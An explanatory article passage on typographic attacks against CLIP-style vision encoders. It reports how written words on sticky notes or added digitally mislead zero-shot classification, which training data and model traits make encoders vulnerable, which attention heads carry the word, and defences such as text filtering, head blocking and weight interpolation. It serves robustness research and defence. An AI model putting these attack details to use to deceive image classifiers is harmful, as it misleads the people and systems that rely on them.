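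The encoders classified each picture zero-shot, with only the object's name and the attack word as possible labels. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so an accuracy of 40% is worse than chance. It means that the model labeled 60% of the photographs with the attack word. Researchers call this share the attack success rate. With only two labels, it equals 100% minus the accuracy.

On average, accuracy was 26 points lower with the handwritten word than without it, and 36 points lower with the digital word. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

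| Encoder | No word | Handwritten word | Digital word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI CLIP, ResNet-50 | 97.8 | 36.6 | 22.4 |
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 96.5 | 60.8 | 33.6 |
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 97.6 | 39.7 | 20.2 |
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 99.1 | 40.1 | 26.6 |
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14, 336-pixel images | 99.2 | 33.9 | 26.4 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, trained on LAION-2B | 99.1 | 62.5 | 48.2 |
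| OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14, trained on LAION-2B | 99.4 | 70.9 | 58.9 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.2 | 81.4 | 75.5 |

In these names, bigG stands for a vision transformer much larger than "Large" (L), and the last number is the patch width in pixels.

OpenAI's models are the most vulnerable. Eight of the nine scored below 50% with the handwritten word, and none of the other 90 encoders did. OpenAI reported the version for 336-pixel images as its best, with the highest accuracy on sketches and other renditions, but it classified about two thirds of the photographs as the written word. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 also scored about 40% on PAINT and 37% on RTA-100, two earlier and less varied sets of photographs with misleading notes, so the result doesn't depend on this particular set of pictures.

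The average loss of 26 points understates the problem for the encoders that people are likely to use. The average includes 13 encoders whose accuracy changed by less than two points when the word was present. All 13 were trained on relatively small image datasets, and they classified only 73% to 91% of the photographs correctly even without the word. They probably couldn't recognize written words well enough for the notes to affect them.

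The two-label test is unlike most real uses of CLIP. Without a misleading word, the task is easy because an encoder only has to tell a clock from something unrelated, such as a taxi. That is why OpenAI's best model scores 99.2% here, compared with 76.2% on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The test also always includes the attack word as a possible answer. In a program that sorts fruit, with no class for electronic devices, a note saying "iPod" would probably do less harm. But an attacker who knows or can guess the program's classes can write one of those instead.

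### Handwriting compared with digital text

Most studies of typographic attacks add the text digitally, since photographing hundreds of notes is slow. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that digital text is a fair substitute for handwriting and that digital attacks are just as effective as real ones, but their own figures show that digital words are more effective against CLIP-type encoders.

For the encoders that scored above 90% without a word, they counted how often each form of attack succeeded on the same scene. On average, across the 1,162 scenes:

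| Outcome | Scenes | Share (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither form succeeded | 648 | 56 |
| Both forms succeeded | 341 | 29 |
| Only the digital word succeeded | 154 | 13 |
| Only the handwritten word succeeded | 18 | 2 |

Handwritten and digital words had the same outcome in about 85% of the scenes. When the handwritten word misled an encoder, the digital one almost always did too. But the digital word succeeded in 43% of the scenes and the handwritten one in only 31%. Digital text is thus a good way to find vulnerable scenes, but it tends to exaggerate how often a real note would work.

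Printed letters are probably easier for the encoders to read than handwriting. OpenAI's smallest convolutional network scored 36.6% with handwriting and 22.4% with digital text, while the largest scored 32.0% and 31.8%. Perhaps larger networks read handwriting nearly as well as print, although this pattern is less clear in OpenAI's vision transformers.

The comparison also covers only one kind of digital text, because SynthSCAM puts the word on a sticky note that was already in the scene. Many other experiments put words directly over a picture, or repeat them, as OpenAI did. SCAM doesn't show how closely those attacks correspond to handwritten ones.

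### What makes an encoder more or less vulnerable

Westerhoff and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between an encoder's number of parameters and how much accuracy it lost to a misleading word. The training data matter a great deal, however. ViT-B/16 encoders that the OpenCLIP team trained on different datasets scored from 68% to 92% with the handwritten word.

Image patch size also seems to matter. Westerhoff and colleagues report that encoders with smaller patches were generally more vulnerable. They base this on six models trained on LAION-2B, but those models also differ in size, and only one has 32-pixel patches. The full results allow a closer comparison, because several developers each trained the same "Base" model with two patch sizes on the same data.

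| Training data | Accuracy with 32-pixel patches (%) | Accuracy with 16-pixel patches (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 60.8 | 39.7 |
| MetaCLIP, 400 million pairs | 77.0 | 58.7 |
| MetaCLIP, full collection | 79.9 | 60.8 |
| DataComp-XL | 79.3 | 68.4 |
| LAION-2B | 74.7 | 69.2 |
| LAION-400M | 63.5 | 68.9 |

With five of the six collections, the encoder with smaller patches lost more accuracy to the handwritten word. An encoder with 16-pixel patches divides a picture into four times as many pieces as one with 32-pixel patches, which may help it distinguish letters. LAION-400M showed the opposite result, so patch size isn't the only factor.

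SigLIP encoders were less vulnerable than most CLIP models, but they were also trained on different data. To separate the effects of design and data, Westerhoff and colleagues compared SigLIP and CLIP encoders trained on the same collection. With the handwritten word, SigLIP averaged 75.8% and CLIP 69.0%. However, each average covers only two encoders, and almost all of the difference comes from the larger pair, where SigLIP led by more than 12 points, compared with one point in the smaller pair. This is weak evidence that SigLIP's design helps, and even the SigLIP encoder in the main table lost almost 18 points.

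Accuracy, averaged over all 99 encoders, was also lower when the note covered more of the photograph. Westerhoff and colleagues did not vary the size of the note within a scene, so other differences between the photographs could contribute to this trend. For instance, the objects in photographs with larger notes may be smaller and harder to recognise. But earlier experiments with digitally added text also found that larger text was more effective, so the size of the writing is probably at least part of the cause.

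## Why did CLIP learn to read?

CLIP learned to read because web captions often repeat words visible in the picture, and reading those words is an easy way to match a caption to its picture. A CLIP model trained only on pictures without text recognises objects just as well and loses little accuracy when a misleading word appears in the image. But models trained this way tend to do worse on tasks where the text matters.

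### How reading helps in training

During training, CLIP has to pick the right caption for each picture from 32,768. In LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned web images, one picture contains every word of its caption, "Wine Sense: The Art of Appreciating Wine by Steve Shipley". If several captions describe books about wine, recognising the book isn't enough to choose between them, but a model that can read "Shipley" will probably find the right one. Training therefore rewards reading as well as recognising objects.

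*Less is More* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found direct evidence of this effect in the training loss. About 40% of the pictures in its web data contained text. Ordinary CLIP models had a lower loss on random batches of this data than on batches without text, while models trained without readable text had a higher loss on the random batches. So pictures with text are easier to match only for a model that has learned to use the text.

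OpenAI's 2021 CLIP paper mentions that digitally rendered text was common in the model's training data. The best evidence on how often captions repeat such text comes from LAION-2B.

### Repeated words in LAION-2B

Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran a text-recognition program on nearly all of LAION-2B and compared the words it found with each caption. They call a caption that shares at least one word with its picture a parrot caption. They found that:

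- 54.6% of the pictures contain text.
- 33.4% of all pictures have a parrot caption. Among pictures with text, the share is 61%.
- 15.4% of the words in captions also appear in the picture, or 30.5% if near matches count, to allow for recognition errors.

The paper's introduction puts the share of parrot captions among pictures with text at over 90%, but the paper's own counts give 61%. Even the 61% includes some trivial matches, because the published matching rule counts words such as "the".

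To find out how much CLIP relies on text in pictures, Lin and colleagues erased the text and filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels. As a control, they erased areas whose shapes came from the text in other pictures. They then used OpenAI's ViT-B/32 model to measure how similar each picture was to its caption.

| Pictures | Mean similarity to caption |
| --- | --- |
| Without text | 0.322 |
| With text, unchanged | 0.336 |
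| All text erased | 0.297 |
| Control for erasing all text | 0.326 |
| Only words from the caption erased | 0.299 |
| Control for erasing only those words | 0.334 |

Erasing the repeated words lowered the similarity by 0.037, compared with 0.002 for the control. With CLIP's scaling factor at 100, this drop makes the caption's weight in the softmax about 38 times smaller. Erasing the rest of the text made little further difference. Erasing the text raised the similarity for some pictures, for instance where a watermark was unrelated to the caption.

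These pictures may share more text with their captions than web pictures in general do, because LAION's makers chose them with the same CLIP model, keeping only pairs with a similarity of at least 0.28. Lin and colleagues therefore also examined CC12M, a web collection whose makers selected pairs by rules, without CLIP. In CC12M, 37% of the pictures contained text, and 6.2% of caption words appeared in the picture, less than half the share in LAION-2B.

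Erasing all the text from the CC12M pictures lowered the average similarity by only 0.011, but 63% of the pictures had no text to erase. For those with text, the drop works out to about 0.03, not far below the 0.038 in LAION-2B. So CLIP also seems to rely on text in pictures that were not selected using CLIP, although these results don't control for the effect of the erasing itself.

### Training on more or less repeated text

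Lin and colleagues then trained small CLIP models on different parts of LAION-2B. The table shows zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet for models with a ResNet-50 image encoder and 12 million training pairs.

| Training pictures | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Random sample | 36.0 |
| No text | 40.9 |
| All with text | 12.9 |
| All with text, no words shared with the caption | 34.9 |
| All with text, at least 30% of caption words in the picture | 5.5 |
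| All with text, every caption word in the picture | 1.7 |

Text in the pictures did little harm as long as the captions didn't repeat it. With heavy repetition, the models learned almost nothing about objects. But the subsets probably also differ in what the pictures show. Captions that repeat the text often belong to posters, book covers and slides, which may contain few of ImageNet's objects. Lin and colleagues did not control for this, so the table probably overstates the harm from repetition alone.

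One test of reading used images of single words on a blank background. Models trained only on pictures with text gave the highest similarity between the image and the word, and models trained only on pictures without text gave the lowest. In a similar experiment with three million pairs from CC12M, the similarities were 0.220 for training on pictures with text, 0.186 for a random sample and 0.121 for pictures without text. Further raising the share of caption words that also appear in the picture did not improve reading, possibly because captions made up entirely of such words tend to be short.

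### Training without text

These experiments measured reading but not typographic attacks. Cao and colleagues at Apple tested whether removing text from the training data protects a model against these attacks. They started with 1.1 billion image-text pairs and used a text detector to make two altered versions of the data. In one, they removed every picture with text, which left 0.7 billion pairs. In the other, they kept all the pictures but blurred the text until people could not read it. They also trained a model on a random sample of 0.7 billion pairs to check the effect of using fewer pictures. They trained all the models for the same number of steps.

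The attack test, ImageNet-Atr, adds a wrong class name at a random position in each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures. The wrong class is the one that OpenAI's CLIP most often confused with the right one in a small sample of the pictures, or the one with the most similar text embedding if the sample contained no errors for that class. The added words are therefore often close to the truth, such as "goose" on a picture of a duck, which should make the test harder than one with unrelated words.

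| Model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-Atr (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 68.4 | 31.7 |
| All 1.1 billion pairs, ViT-B/16 | 68.7 | 35.7 |
| Random 0.7 billion pairs, ViT-B/16 | 68.2 | 35.7 |
| Text blurred, ViT-B/16 | 68.3 | 45.8 |
| Pictures with text removed, ViT-B/16 | 70.8 | 68.8 |
| All 1.1 billion pairs, ViT-L/14 | 76.0 | 41.5 |
| Pictures with text removed, ViT-L/14 | 76.3 | 74.6 |

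The attack lowered the ordinary ViT-B/16 model's accuracy by 33 points, but lowered the accuracy of the model trained on pictures without text by only 2. The second model was also slightly better on ordinary ImageNet, so its resistance doesn't come from being a weaker model. This is strong evidence that CLIP's weakness to added text comes from the text in its training pictures, though the test used only digital text, not handwritten notes.

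Blurring was much less effective than removal, which is surprising if the blurred words were unreadable. One possible reason is that text detectors miss some words. Removal discards the whole picture once the detector finds any text, but blurring leaves the missed words readable.

Removing pictures that contain text also shrinks the training set. Lin and colleagues removed all pictures with detected text from LAION-2B and filtered the rest for quality, which left 107 million pairs. A model trained on these scored 52.6% on ImageNet, while OpenAI's model, trained on almost four times as many pairs, scored 63.3%. Cao and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with a large collection, but their gain on ImageNet shrank from about 2 points with the smaller model to 0.3 with the larger one. They suggest that larger models may benefit less from this filtering.

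### Do CLIP-based filters spread the weakness?

Most developers don't remove text, and many use an existing CLIP model to choose their training pairs. If CLIP gives high scores to pictures that contain their captions, this filtering could teach new models to read as well. Westerhoff and colleagues suggested this after using their photographs with handwritten notes to compare ViT-B/16 encoders trained on ten datasets.

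Eight of the datasets come from CommonPool, a collection of captioned web images that Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues built to compare ways of selecting training data (*DataComp*, 2023). The table lists the selection rule for each dataset, the number of training examples the model processed (including repeats), and the model's accuracy. The ImageNet scores come from Gadre and colleagues, except the LAION-400M score, which comes from Cao and colleagues.

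| Dataset | Selection rule | Examples (billions) | ImageNet (%) | With handwritten word (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CommonPool, text filter | Caption contains the name of an ImageNet class, from the full collection | 1.28 | 56.1 | 91.8 |
| CommonPool, image filter | Picture resembles ImageNet pictures | 1.28 | 57.2 | 91.0 |
| CommonPool, basic filter | English caption, minimum caption length and picture size | 1.28 | 51.6 | 90.1 |
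| CommonPool, unfiltered | None | 1.28 | 45.9 | 88.7 |
| DataComp, large | Image filter and CLIP filter combined | 1.28 | 63.1 | 80.1 |
| CommonPool, LAION filter | English caption, similarity above 0.28 in OpenAI's ViT-B/32 | 1.28 | 55.3 | 79.2 |
| CommonPool, CLIP filter | Top 30% by similarity in OpenAI's ViT-L/14 | 1.28 | 57.8 | 71.2 |
| LAION-2B | English caption, CLIP similarity | 34 | 70.2 | 69.2 |
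| LAION-400M | CLIP similarity | 13 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| DataComp, extra large | Image filter and CLIP filter combined | 13 | 73.5 | 68.4 |

The full range, from 91.8% to 68.4%, exaggerates the effect of filtering, because the three most vulnerable models trained on at least ten times as many examples as the others. The first seven rows are a fairer comparison. In them, the four models trained without filtering by CLIP similarity scored about 89% or more with the misleading word, and the three trained with it scored about 80% or less. The model trained with the CLIP filter was 20 points worse under attack than the one trained with the image filter, and a difference in general ability can't explain that gap because their ImageNet accuracy was nearly the same.

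The pattern partly holds at a larger scale. Among ViT-L/14 models trained on about 13 billion examples from CommonPool, the model with the CLIP filter scored 57.6% with the handwritten word, compared with 74.7% for the unfiltered model. The model with the LAION filter scored 74.9%, about the same as the unfiltered model, but with digital words it scored 59.1%, compared with 68.6% for the unfiltered model.

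The LAION filter may do less harm because it uses the smaller ViT-B/32, which is less easily misled by handwritten words than ViT-L/14 and perhaps gives less weight to text when scoring pairs. This is only a guess, since the two filters also differ in strictness and language.

Westerhoff and colleagues did not count the repeated words in each dataset, but results from Lin and colleagues provide part of the missing evidence. Lin's team sorted pictures containing text by how much erasing the text lowered CLIP's similarity score. From the least to the most text-dependent group, the average score before erasing rose from 0.319 to 0.376, while ImageNet accuracy after training on three million pairs from each group fell from 18.1% to 0.9%. So a filter that keeps the highest-scoring pictures can favour those that mainly train a model to read.

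Filtering with CLIP can't explain why the original CLIP learned to read, because no earlier CLIP existed to filter its training data. Yet OpenAI's ViT-B/16 is more vulnerable to handwritten words than any of the ten models in the table. The two ViT-B/16 versions of MetaCLIP, Meta's attempt to reproduce OpenAI's data collection without CLIP scores, are also more vulnerable than all ten. The web evidently contains enough captions that repeat the text in their images for a model to learn to read without a CLIP filter. It remains unclear why OpenAI's models are so much more vulnerable than the rest.

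How easily text misleads a model is also somewhat different from how well the model reads. On the single-word images, Lin and colleagues measured a higher average similarity for a model trained on LAION-2B (0.368) than for OpenAI's (0.317), and concluded that the LAION model had the stronger bias towards text. Yet OpenAI's model is more vulnerable to handwritten notes. Their conclusion is doubtful because raw similarities are hard to compare between models with different embedding spaces.

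### Less vulnerable, or less able to read?

The least vulnerable models may not have trained long enough to read well. In DataComp, a ViT-B/16 model had 80.1% accuracy on images with the handwritten word after training on 1.28 billion examples. A model with the same design and selection rule had only 68.4% after about 13 billion, although its ImageNet accuracy was 10 points higher.

The handwritten words hardly affected the encoders trained on the least data. Among ViT-B/32 models trained on 128 million examples, the one trained on CLIP-filtered data scored 90.7% with the handwritten word and the one trained on unfiltered data scored 89.8%, so the filter's effect had not yet appeared. Both models could already tell most objects from an unrelated alternative, so reading apparently develops later in training than simple object recognition. The models at the top of the table might therefore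 become much more vulnerable with further training.

### What CLIP gains from reading

In its 2021 paper, OpenAI tested CLIP's reading on sentences from film reviews, rendered as images. A classifier fitted to CLIP's image features told positive from negative reviews with 80.5% accuracy, about as well as a simple language method given the text itself. CLIP did less well on handwritten digits, where its zero-shot accuracy was 88%, lower than that of a basic classifier working directly on the pixels. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, CLIP models that were better at reading also did better on these digits.

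To test more demanding tasks, Lin and colleagues used BLIP, a related model that can also answer questions and write captions. They trained it on three million pairs from LAION-2B and then on each task. The table gives two tasks that require reading and two that mostly don't. In the retrieval tasks, the model finds the picture that matches a caption.

| Training pictures | Questions about text (%) | Retrieval, captions about text (%) | General questions (%) | Retrieval, ordinary captions (%) |
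| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random sample | 15.4 | 56.3 | 71.1 | 48.9 |
| No text | 13.7 | 31.8 | 71.2 | 50.0 |
| All with text | 19.1 | 70.1 | 68.9 | 42.9 |

Training without text lowered the model's score by 24 points on retrieval with captions about text and raised it by only 1 point on ordinary retrieval. The results may not apply exactly to CLIP, but they show how much worse a system could become at finding book covers, logos or slogans. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their filtered CLIP may be unable to read and would overlook the title in a picture of a book. They recommend a separate text-recognition program for such tasks, but did not measure how much reading ability their model had lost.

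## Where in the network does the written word take over?

The written word takes over when a small group of attention heads, mostly in the second half of the image encoder, copies it from the patches into the class token. When Hufe and colleagues blocked eight of the 144 heads in a "Base" CLIP model, its accuracy rose by about 20 points on pictures with misleading words and hardly changed on ordinary pictures. It is less clear exactly which heads matter, and whether blocking them makes CLIP worse at recognising sketches.

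### Words and objects in the final embedding

*Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) looked for written words in the image encoder's final output. The researchers first used only the image encoder to match ImageNet photographs to images of written class names. It chose the right name for 10.6% of the photographs, compared with 0.1% by chance. So the encoder connects a written word with the thing it names, as the multimodal neurons suggest.

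But CLIP also recognises meaningless strings. It matched pictures of random letters to the correct text among 20,000 strings 62% of the time, compared with 76% for real words. Recognising the letters in a word therefore seems partly separate from processing its meaning.

To separate the two kinds of content, the researchers trained a matrix W that turns CLIP's embedding of 512 numbers into a shorter one. They chose a word for each of a set of ImageNet photographs, using random letters instead half of the time. They then made a picture of the text on a white background and a copy of the photograph with the text on it. From these images they formed two groups of pairs.

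Spelling pairs:

- the picture of the word and the word as text
- the photograph with the word and the picture of the word
- the photograph with the word and the word as text

Object pairs:

- the original photograph and its class name
- the photograph with the word and the original class name
- the photograph with the word and the original photograph

Each pair has a contrastive loss like the one OpenAI used to train CLIP, computed after W has shortened the embeddings. Write S for the sum of the three spelling losses and O for the sum of the three object losses. The researchers trained one version of W to keep the writing and another to discard it:

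L(learn to spell) = S − O + γ · ‖I − WWᵀ‖

L(forget to spell) = O − S + γ · ‖I − WWᵀ‖

The last term, with γ = 0.5, pushes the new axes to be at right angles and of equal length. W can then drop directions from the embedding but can't stretch the ones it keeps. Each final version uses all three of the losses to be minimised but only one of those to be maximised. "Learn to spell" worked best with 64 dimensions and "forget to spell" with 256.

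| Task (accuracy in %) | CLIP | Learn to spell | Forget to spell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name the object, no added word | 56.7 | 0.2 | 50.4 |
| Name the object, word added | 33.0 | 0.1 | 40.6 |
| Find the word, white background | 76.3 | 91.9 | 1.4 |
| Find the word, on a photograph | 62.6 | 90.3 | 0.2 |

The 64-dimensional version, "learn to spell", reads better than CLIP but can barely recognise objects. "Forget to spell" can hardly read, but it still recognises most of the objects that CLIP does. When the researchers used "learn to spell" to guide an image generator, the generator drew legible letters. With "forget to spell", it usually drew the thing the word stands for.

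Words and objects thus occupy largely different directions in the embedding, and a linear step is enough to separate them. The separation is incomplete, since "forget to spell" lost 6 points on ordinary photographs and another 10 when a word was added. The method works only on the finished embedding, so it can't show which part of the network introduced the information about the word.

### Dividing the embedding among attention heads

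Because each layer adds its output to the class token's vector, the final embedding is a sum of contributions that researchers can examine one at a time. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, wrote it as

embedding = starting value + Σ (attention layers) + Σ (small networks)

and measured each part by replacing it with its average over many images. Replacing the contributions of all the small networks in OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Replacing those of the attention layers also made little difference, except for the last four. Those four layers make most of the direct contribution to the embedding.

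An attention layer's contribution is a sum over its heads. Each head's share lies in the same space as CLIP's text embeddings, so researchers can label it with text descriptions. Gandelsman and colleagues started with about 3,500 descriptions, such as "An image with dogs". For each head, their program picked the description that accounted for the most variation in the head's output across images, subtracted that description's direction from the output, and repeated the search on what was left.

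Some heads had a clear speciality, such as colours, shapes or places. The top five descriptions for head 8 in layer 22 (counting from zero) were all of the form "A photo with the letter V", with the letters V, F, D, T and X. Other heads were mixed. The descriptions for one head in layer 23 included the letters N and J, but also "A fin" and "Unusual angle". *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) similarly notes that CLIP's convolutional versions have few heads compared with the number of concepts CLIP learns, so each head has to encode several.

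The decomposition counts only what a head adds directly to the embedding. If a head in the middle of the network passes information about text to the class token, and later heads respond to it, the decomposition counts the effect under the later heads. Gandelsman and colleagues also did not study typographic attacks, so their letter head only suggested where to look.

### Where the class token picks up the word

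Hufe and colleagues tracked written words through the layers of five OpenCLIP models, ranging in size from Base to bigG. They added a wrong class name to each picture in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. At every layer, they trained two linear classifiers on the class token, one to predict the object and one to predict the added word.

The object classifier improved gradually from layer to layer. The word classifier did poorly in the early layers, then improved sharply in the second half of the network. By the last layer, it identified the added word in more than 99% of cases in every model. The improvements came after attention layers, while the small networks between them tended to lower accuracy, so the researchers searched the attention heads for the source.

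Their score measures how much of a head's attention goes to text. They took 10,000 photographs with little writing in them and added text at the bottom, so they knew which patches contained it. For each photograph x, they divided the class token's attention to the text patches by its attention to all patches, and added up the results:

T(head) = Σₓ [attention to text patches / attention to all patches]

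Suppose that, for one photograph, the class token gives 40% of its attention to itself, 45% to patches with text and 15% to the other patches. The photograph then adds 45/(45 + 15), or 0.75, to the head's score.

In the "Base" model, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the mean. All of them were in the second half of the network, and the word classifier began to improve sharply only after the layers that contained them.

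The researchers then built a set of heads to block, which they call a circuit. They removed the heads' contributions to the class token one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring head. They kept a head in the circuit if blocking it improved accuracy on the pictures with added words. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary pictures had fallen by one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row brought no improvement. The circuits contained 8 heads in the "Base" model, 29 in the "Large" model, and between 24 and 29 in the three larger ones.

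### Turning the heads up and down

Blocking is an all-or-nothing test, so Hufe and colleagues also varied the influence of the circuit gradually. They set the attention that the class token gives to itself to a chosen value α and scaled its attention to the patches so that the total remained one:

new attention to patch j = (1 − α) · old attention to patch j / old attention to all patches

In the invented example, raising α from 0.4 to 0.9 cuts the attention to text from 45% to 7.5%. At α = 1, the head takes nothing from the picture. The attacks became less effective as the researchers raised α in the circuit's heads, and more effective as they lowered it.

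At least one head seems to make a similar adjustment without any intervention. In the "Base" model, head 5 in layer 6, which has the highest text score, directs more of the class token's attention to the patches when a picture contains writing. If one picture with an added word and one without are chosen at random, this attention is higher for the picture with the word about 89% of the time. Some unaltered ImageNet pictures also produced high values, and many of these contained watermarks or copyright notices. When there is no text, the head apparently leaves most of the attention on the class token itself and so adds little information from the picture.

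### Probing heads with random directions

A head that attends strongly to a patch with text might transmit only the colour of the letters, so high attention doesn't prove that it passes on the word. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines attention with the content that a head transmits.

For each patch j, a head has an attention weight Aⱼ and a value vector vⱼ, which holds the information it can take from that patch. The method picks a direction u in the space of these vectors. If u happened to stand for "written text", the projection Vⱼ = ⟨vⱼ, u⟩ would measure how much of that concept the patch offers. The head's output then contains the weighted average

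F = Σⱼ Aⱼ · Vⱼ

and the attribution of patch j is

Aⱼ · (Vⱼ − F)

This is the rate at which F changes as the head's raw, pre-softmax attention score for the patch increases. Attention weights sum to one, so extra attention to one patch reduces attention to the others. The shift raises F only if the patch contributes more of the concept than the current average. A patch therefore gets a high attribution only if it has both substantial attention and an above-average value.

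Here is an invented case with three patches:

| Patch | A | V | A · (V − F) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.24 |
| Apple | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.04 |
| Background | 0.2 | 0 | −0.28 |

F is 0.8 + 0.6 + 0 = 1.4. The text and the apple receive equal attention, but the text has six times the apple's attribution.

The text attribution score sets negative attributions to zero and compares the average for patches with text, m(text), with the average for the other patches, m(rest):

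score = m(text) / (m(text) + m(rest))

In the example, m(text) is 0.24 and m(rest) is (0.04 + 0) / 2 = 0.02, so the score is about 0.92. A score near 1 means the direction responds almost entirely to text patches.

Nobody knows in advance which direction stands for text, and learning one takes data and computing time. Liu and colleagues draw directions at random instead, 16 for every dimension of the space they probe. If a single direction has a chance p of matching the concept well enough, the number needed to find at least one match with probability P is

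K ≥ ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p)

With p = 1%, for example, 299 directions give a 95% chance. The researchers argue that p is much higher within one head than in the full network, because fewer other concepts interfere in the smaller space.

This argument supports the method less than it seems to, because a head's score is the average over all its random directions, including the many that match nothing. The average can still rank heads, but its absolute size means little. The ranking appears stable, since repeating the procedure with four sets of random directions gave similar results in most tests.

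To select heads, Liu and colleagues compare each one with the others in its layer:

z = (head's score − layer's mean score) / layer's standard deviation

The search covers only the last 20% of the layers and by default selects heads with z above 1. On ViT-H/14, thresholds of 0.5, 1 and 2 select 24, 15 and 4 heads. These counts don't measure how many heads transmit text, because if the scores in a layer followed a normal distribution, about 31%, 16% and 2% of the heads would exceed the three thresholds regardless of what the heads did. The important result is how the model behaves once those heads are blocked.

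Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, later replaced the random directions with learned ones, training a separate set of features for each head. The pictures that activate an object feature look alike (all Siamese cats, for example). Those that activate a text feature may look nothing alike and share only similar words, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor". The paper reports that the features of individual heads are overwhelmingly of one kind or the other. But it leaves heads with intermediate scores unclassified, so the division between object and text heads isn't complete.

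### What the interventions prove

The classifiers and attention scores only show that the activity of certain heads correlates with the presence of the word. The interventions are much stronger evidence because they change the heads while the picture stays the same. The attack weakens when the heads receive less from the patches and strengthens when they receive more, so the heads help cause the error. General damage to the model can't explain why the attack weakens, because accuracy on ordinary pictures mostly stayed within about a percentage point of its original level.

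A few attention heads account for a large share of the effect. Liu and colleagues measured the text confusion rate, the share of attacked images that the model labels with the attack word, on the RTA-100 set of misleading pictures. For ViT-H/14 it was 42.0%. Blocking four heads reduced it to 27.1%, blocking 15 to 15.4%, and blocking 24 to 14.0%. Since the last nine heads made hardly any difference and the model still labeled one picture in seven with the attack word, some of the word's influence must reach the embedding by another route.

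Reading tests also support this. When Hufe and colleagues tested their altered models on picking out the word in a picture from a short list, the models scored 12 to 31 percentage points lower than the originals. The circuits evidently matter for reading in general, not only for attacks, although the altered bigG model still recognised 54% of the words.

Neither study reports the effect of blocking the same number of random heads, which can also improve accuracy. Gandelsman and colleagues tested pictures of birds on misleading backgrounds and blocked heads that encode places. Accuracy on the hardest group rose from 48% to 73%, but blocking ten random heads also raised it to 58% in the best of five trials. Random blocking probably wouldn't match the results on typographic attacks, where changing α could make the error either rarer or more common, but without the comparison it is hard to tell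 how much of the gain is specific to the chosen heads.

The interventions also don't show where CLIP recognises the letters, because both the word classifiers and the circuit blocking apply only to the class token. The patches may well encode the word several layers earlier, and still encode it after the circuit is blocked. The heads are therefore best understood as where the word enters CLIP's overall description of the picture.

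### Do the methods select the same heads?

Neither Hufe and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues list their selected heads in the text or measure how much the two selections overlap, so it is unknown whether both include Gandelsman's letter head. The selections can't be identical in the "Base" model, because Hufe and colleagues' highest-scoring head is in layer 6 of 12 and Liu and colleagues search only the last two or three layers.

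Blocking only late heads works even if the class token has already received the word by then. A classifier trained to find the word can detect information that has little influence on CLIP's answer. Gandelsman and colleagues' results suggest that a head in the middle of the network acts mainly through later layers, so blocking the text heads in those layers could stop the same signal. If so, different sets of heads could give similar protection, and there would be no single correct circuit. None of these studies tested this explanation directly.

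The choice of images may also affect which heads the attention method finds. Hufe and colleagues report that a much smaller random sample of their training images yields nearly the same circuits. But when Liu and colleagues repeated the method with 1,280 ImageNet pictures, ViT-H/14 correctly classified 53.9% of a set of about 180 photographs with handwritten notes, compared with the 72.2% Hufe and colleagues had reported. The set is small, but a gap this large suggests that the two searches found different heads.

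### Do sketches and other renditions suffer?

The experiments don't show whether blocking these heads harms CLIP's recognition of renditions. Hufe and colleagues tested their altered models on aircraft, food, ImageNet-100 and medical images. Liu and colleagues' first paper used ImageNet-100 and a set of questions about pictures. Neither study used ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch.

Stable accuracy on photographs is weak evidence of robustness, because fine-tuned CLIP models with nearly equal ImageNet scores can differ by several points under distribution shift. A head that picks out letters might also help with sketches, since both consist of lines on a plain surface. Gandelsman and colleagues' top five descriptions for one head in layer 20 of the "Large" model include the numbers 5 and 10 as well as "Detailed illustration". But the top descriptions for their letter head in layer 22 show no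 sign that it responds to drawings, so blocking heads of that kind might do no harm. Hufe and colleagues have released their altered models, so other researchers could settle the question for those circuits by testing the models on the two rendition sets.

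## Can the failure be repaired without losing the ability to read?

Researchers can repair much of the failure, but no method removes it completely, and most repairs make the model worse at using text in general. In a 2026 comparison on 1,000 photographs with misleading notes, the best method lowered CLIP's average error rate from 45% to 28%. QuISE, a method for large vision-language models, corrects about 70% of the errors that misleading text causes, but it lowered one model's performance on reading tasks by about a fifth.

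Training CLIP only on pictures without text also works well, but it requires training a new model, while the methods below start from an existing one.

### Averaging old and new weights

*Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) introduced PAINT (Patching with Interpolation). PAINT averages weights as WiSE-FT does, but is meant to improve CLIP on a task it does badly without harming its other abilities.

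One way to repair CLIP's errors on typographic attacks is to fine-tune it on pictures with wrong class names printed on them, using the real object as the right answer, and then take a weighted average of the original and fine-tuned weights. The share given to the fine-tuned weights, α, is chosen by testing the averaged model on held-out pictures from two tasks, the one being repaired and one that CLIP already does well, such as ImageNet. The text encoder's class embeddings stay fixed during fine-tuning, so users can still name any classes they like.

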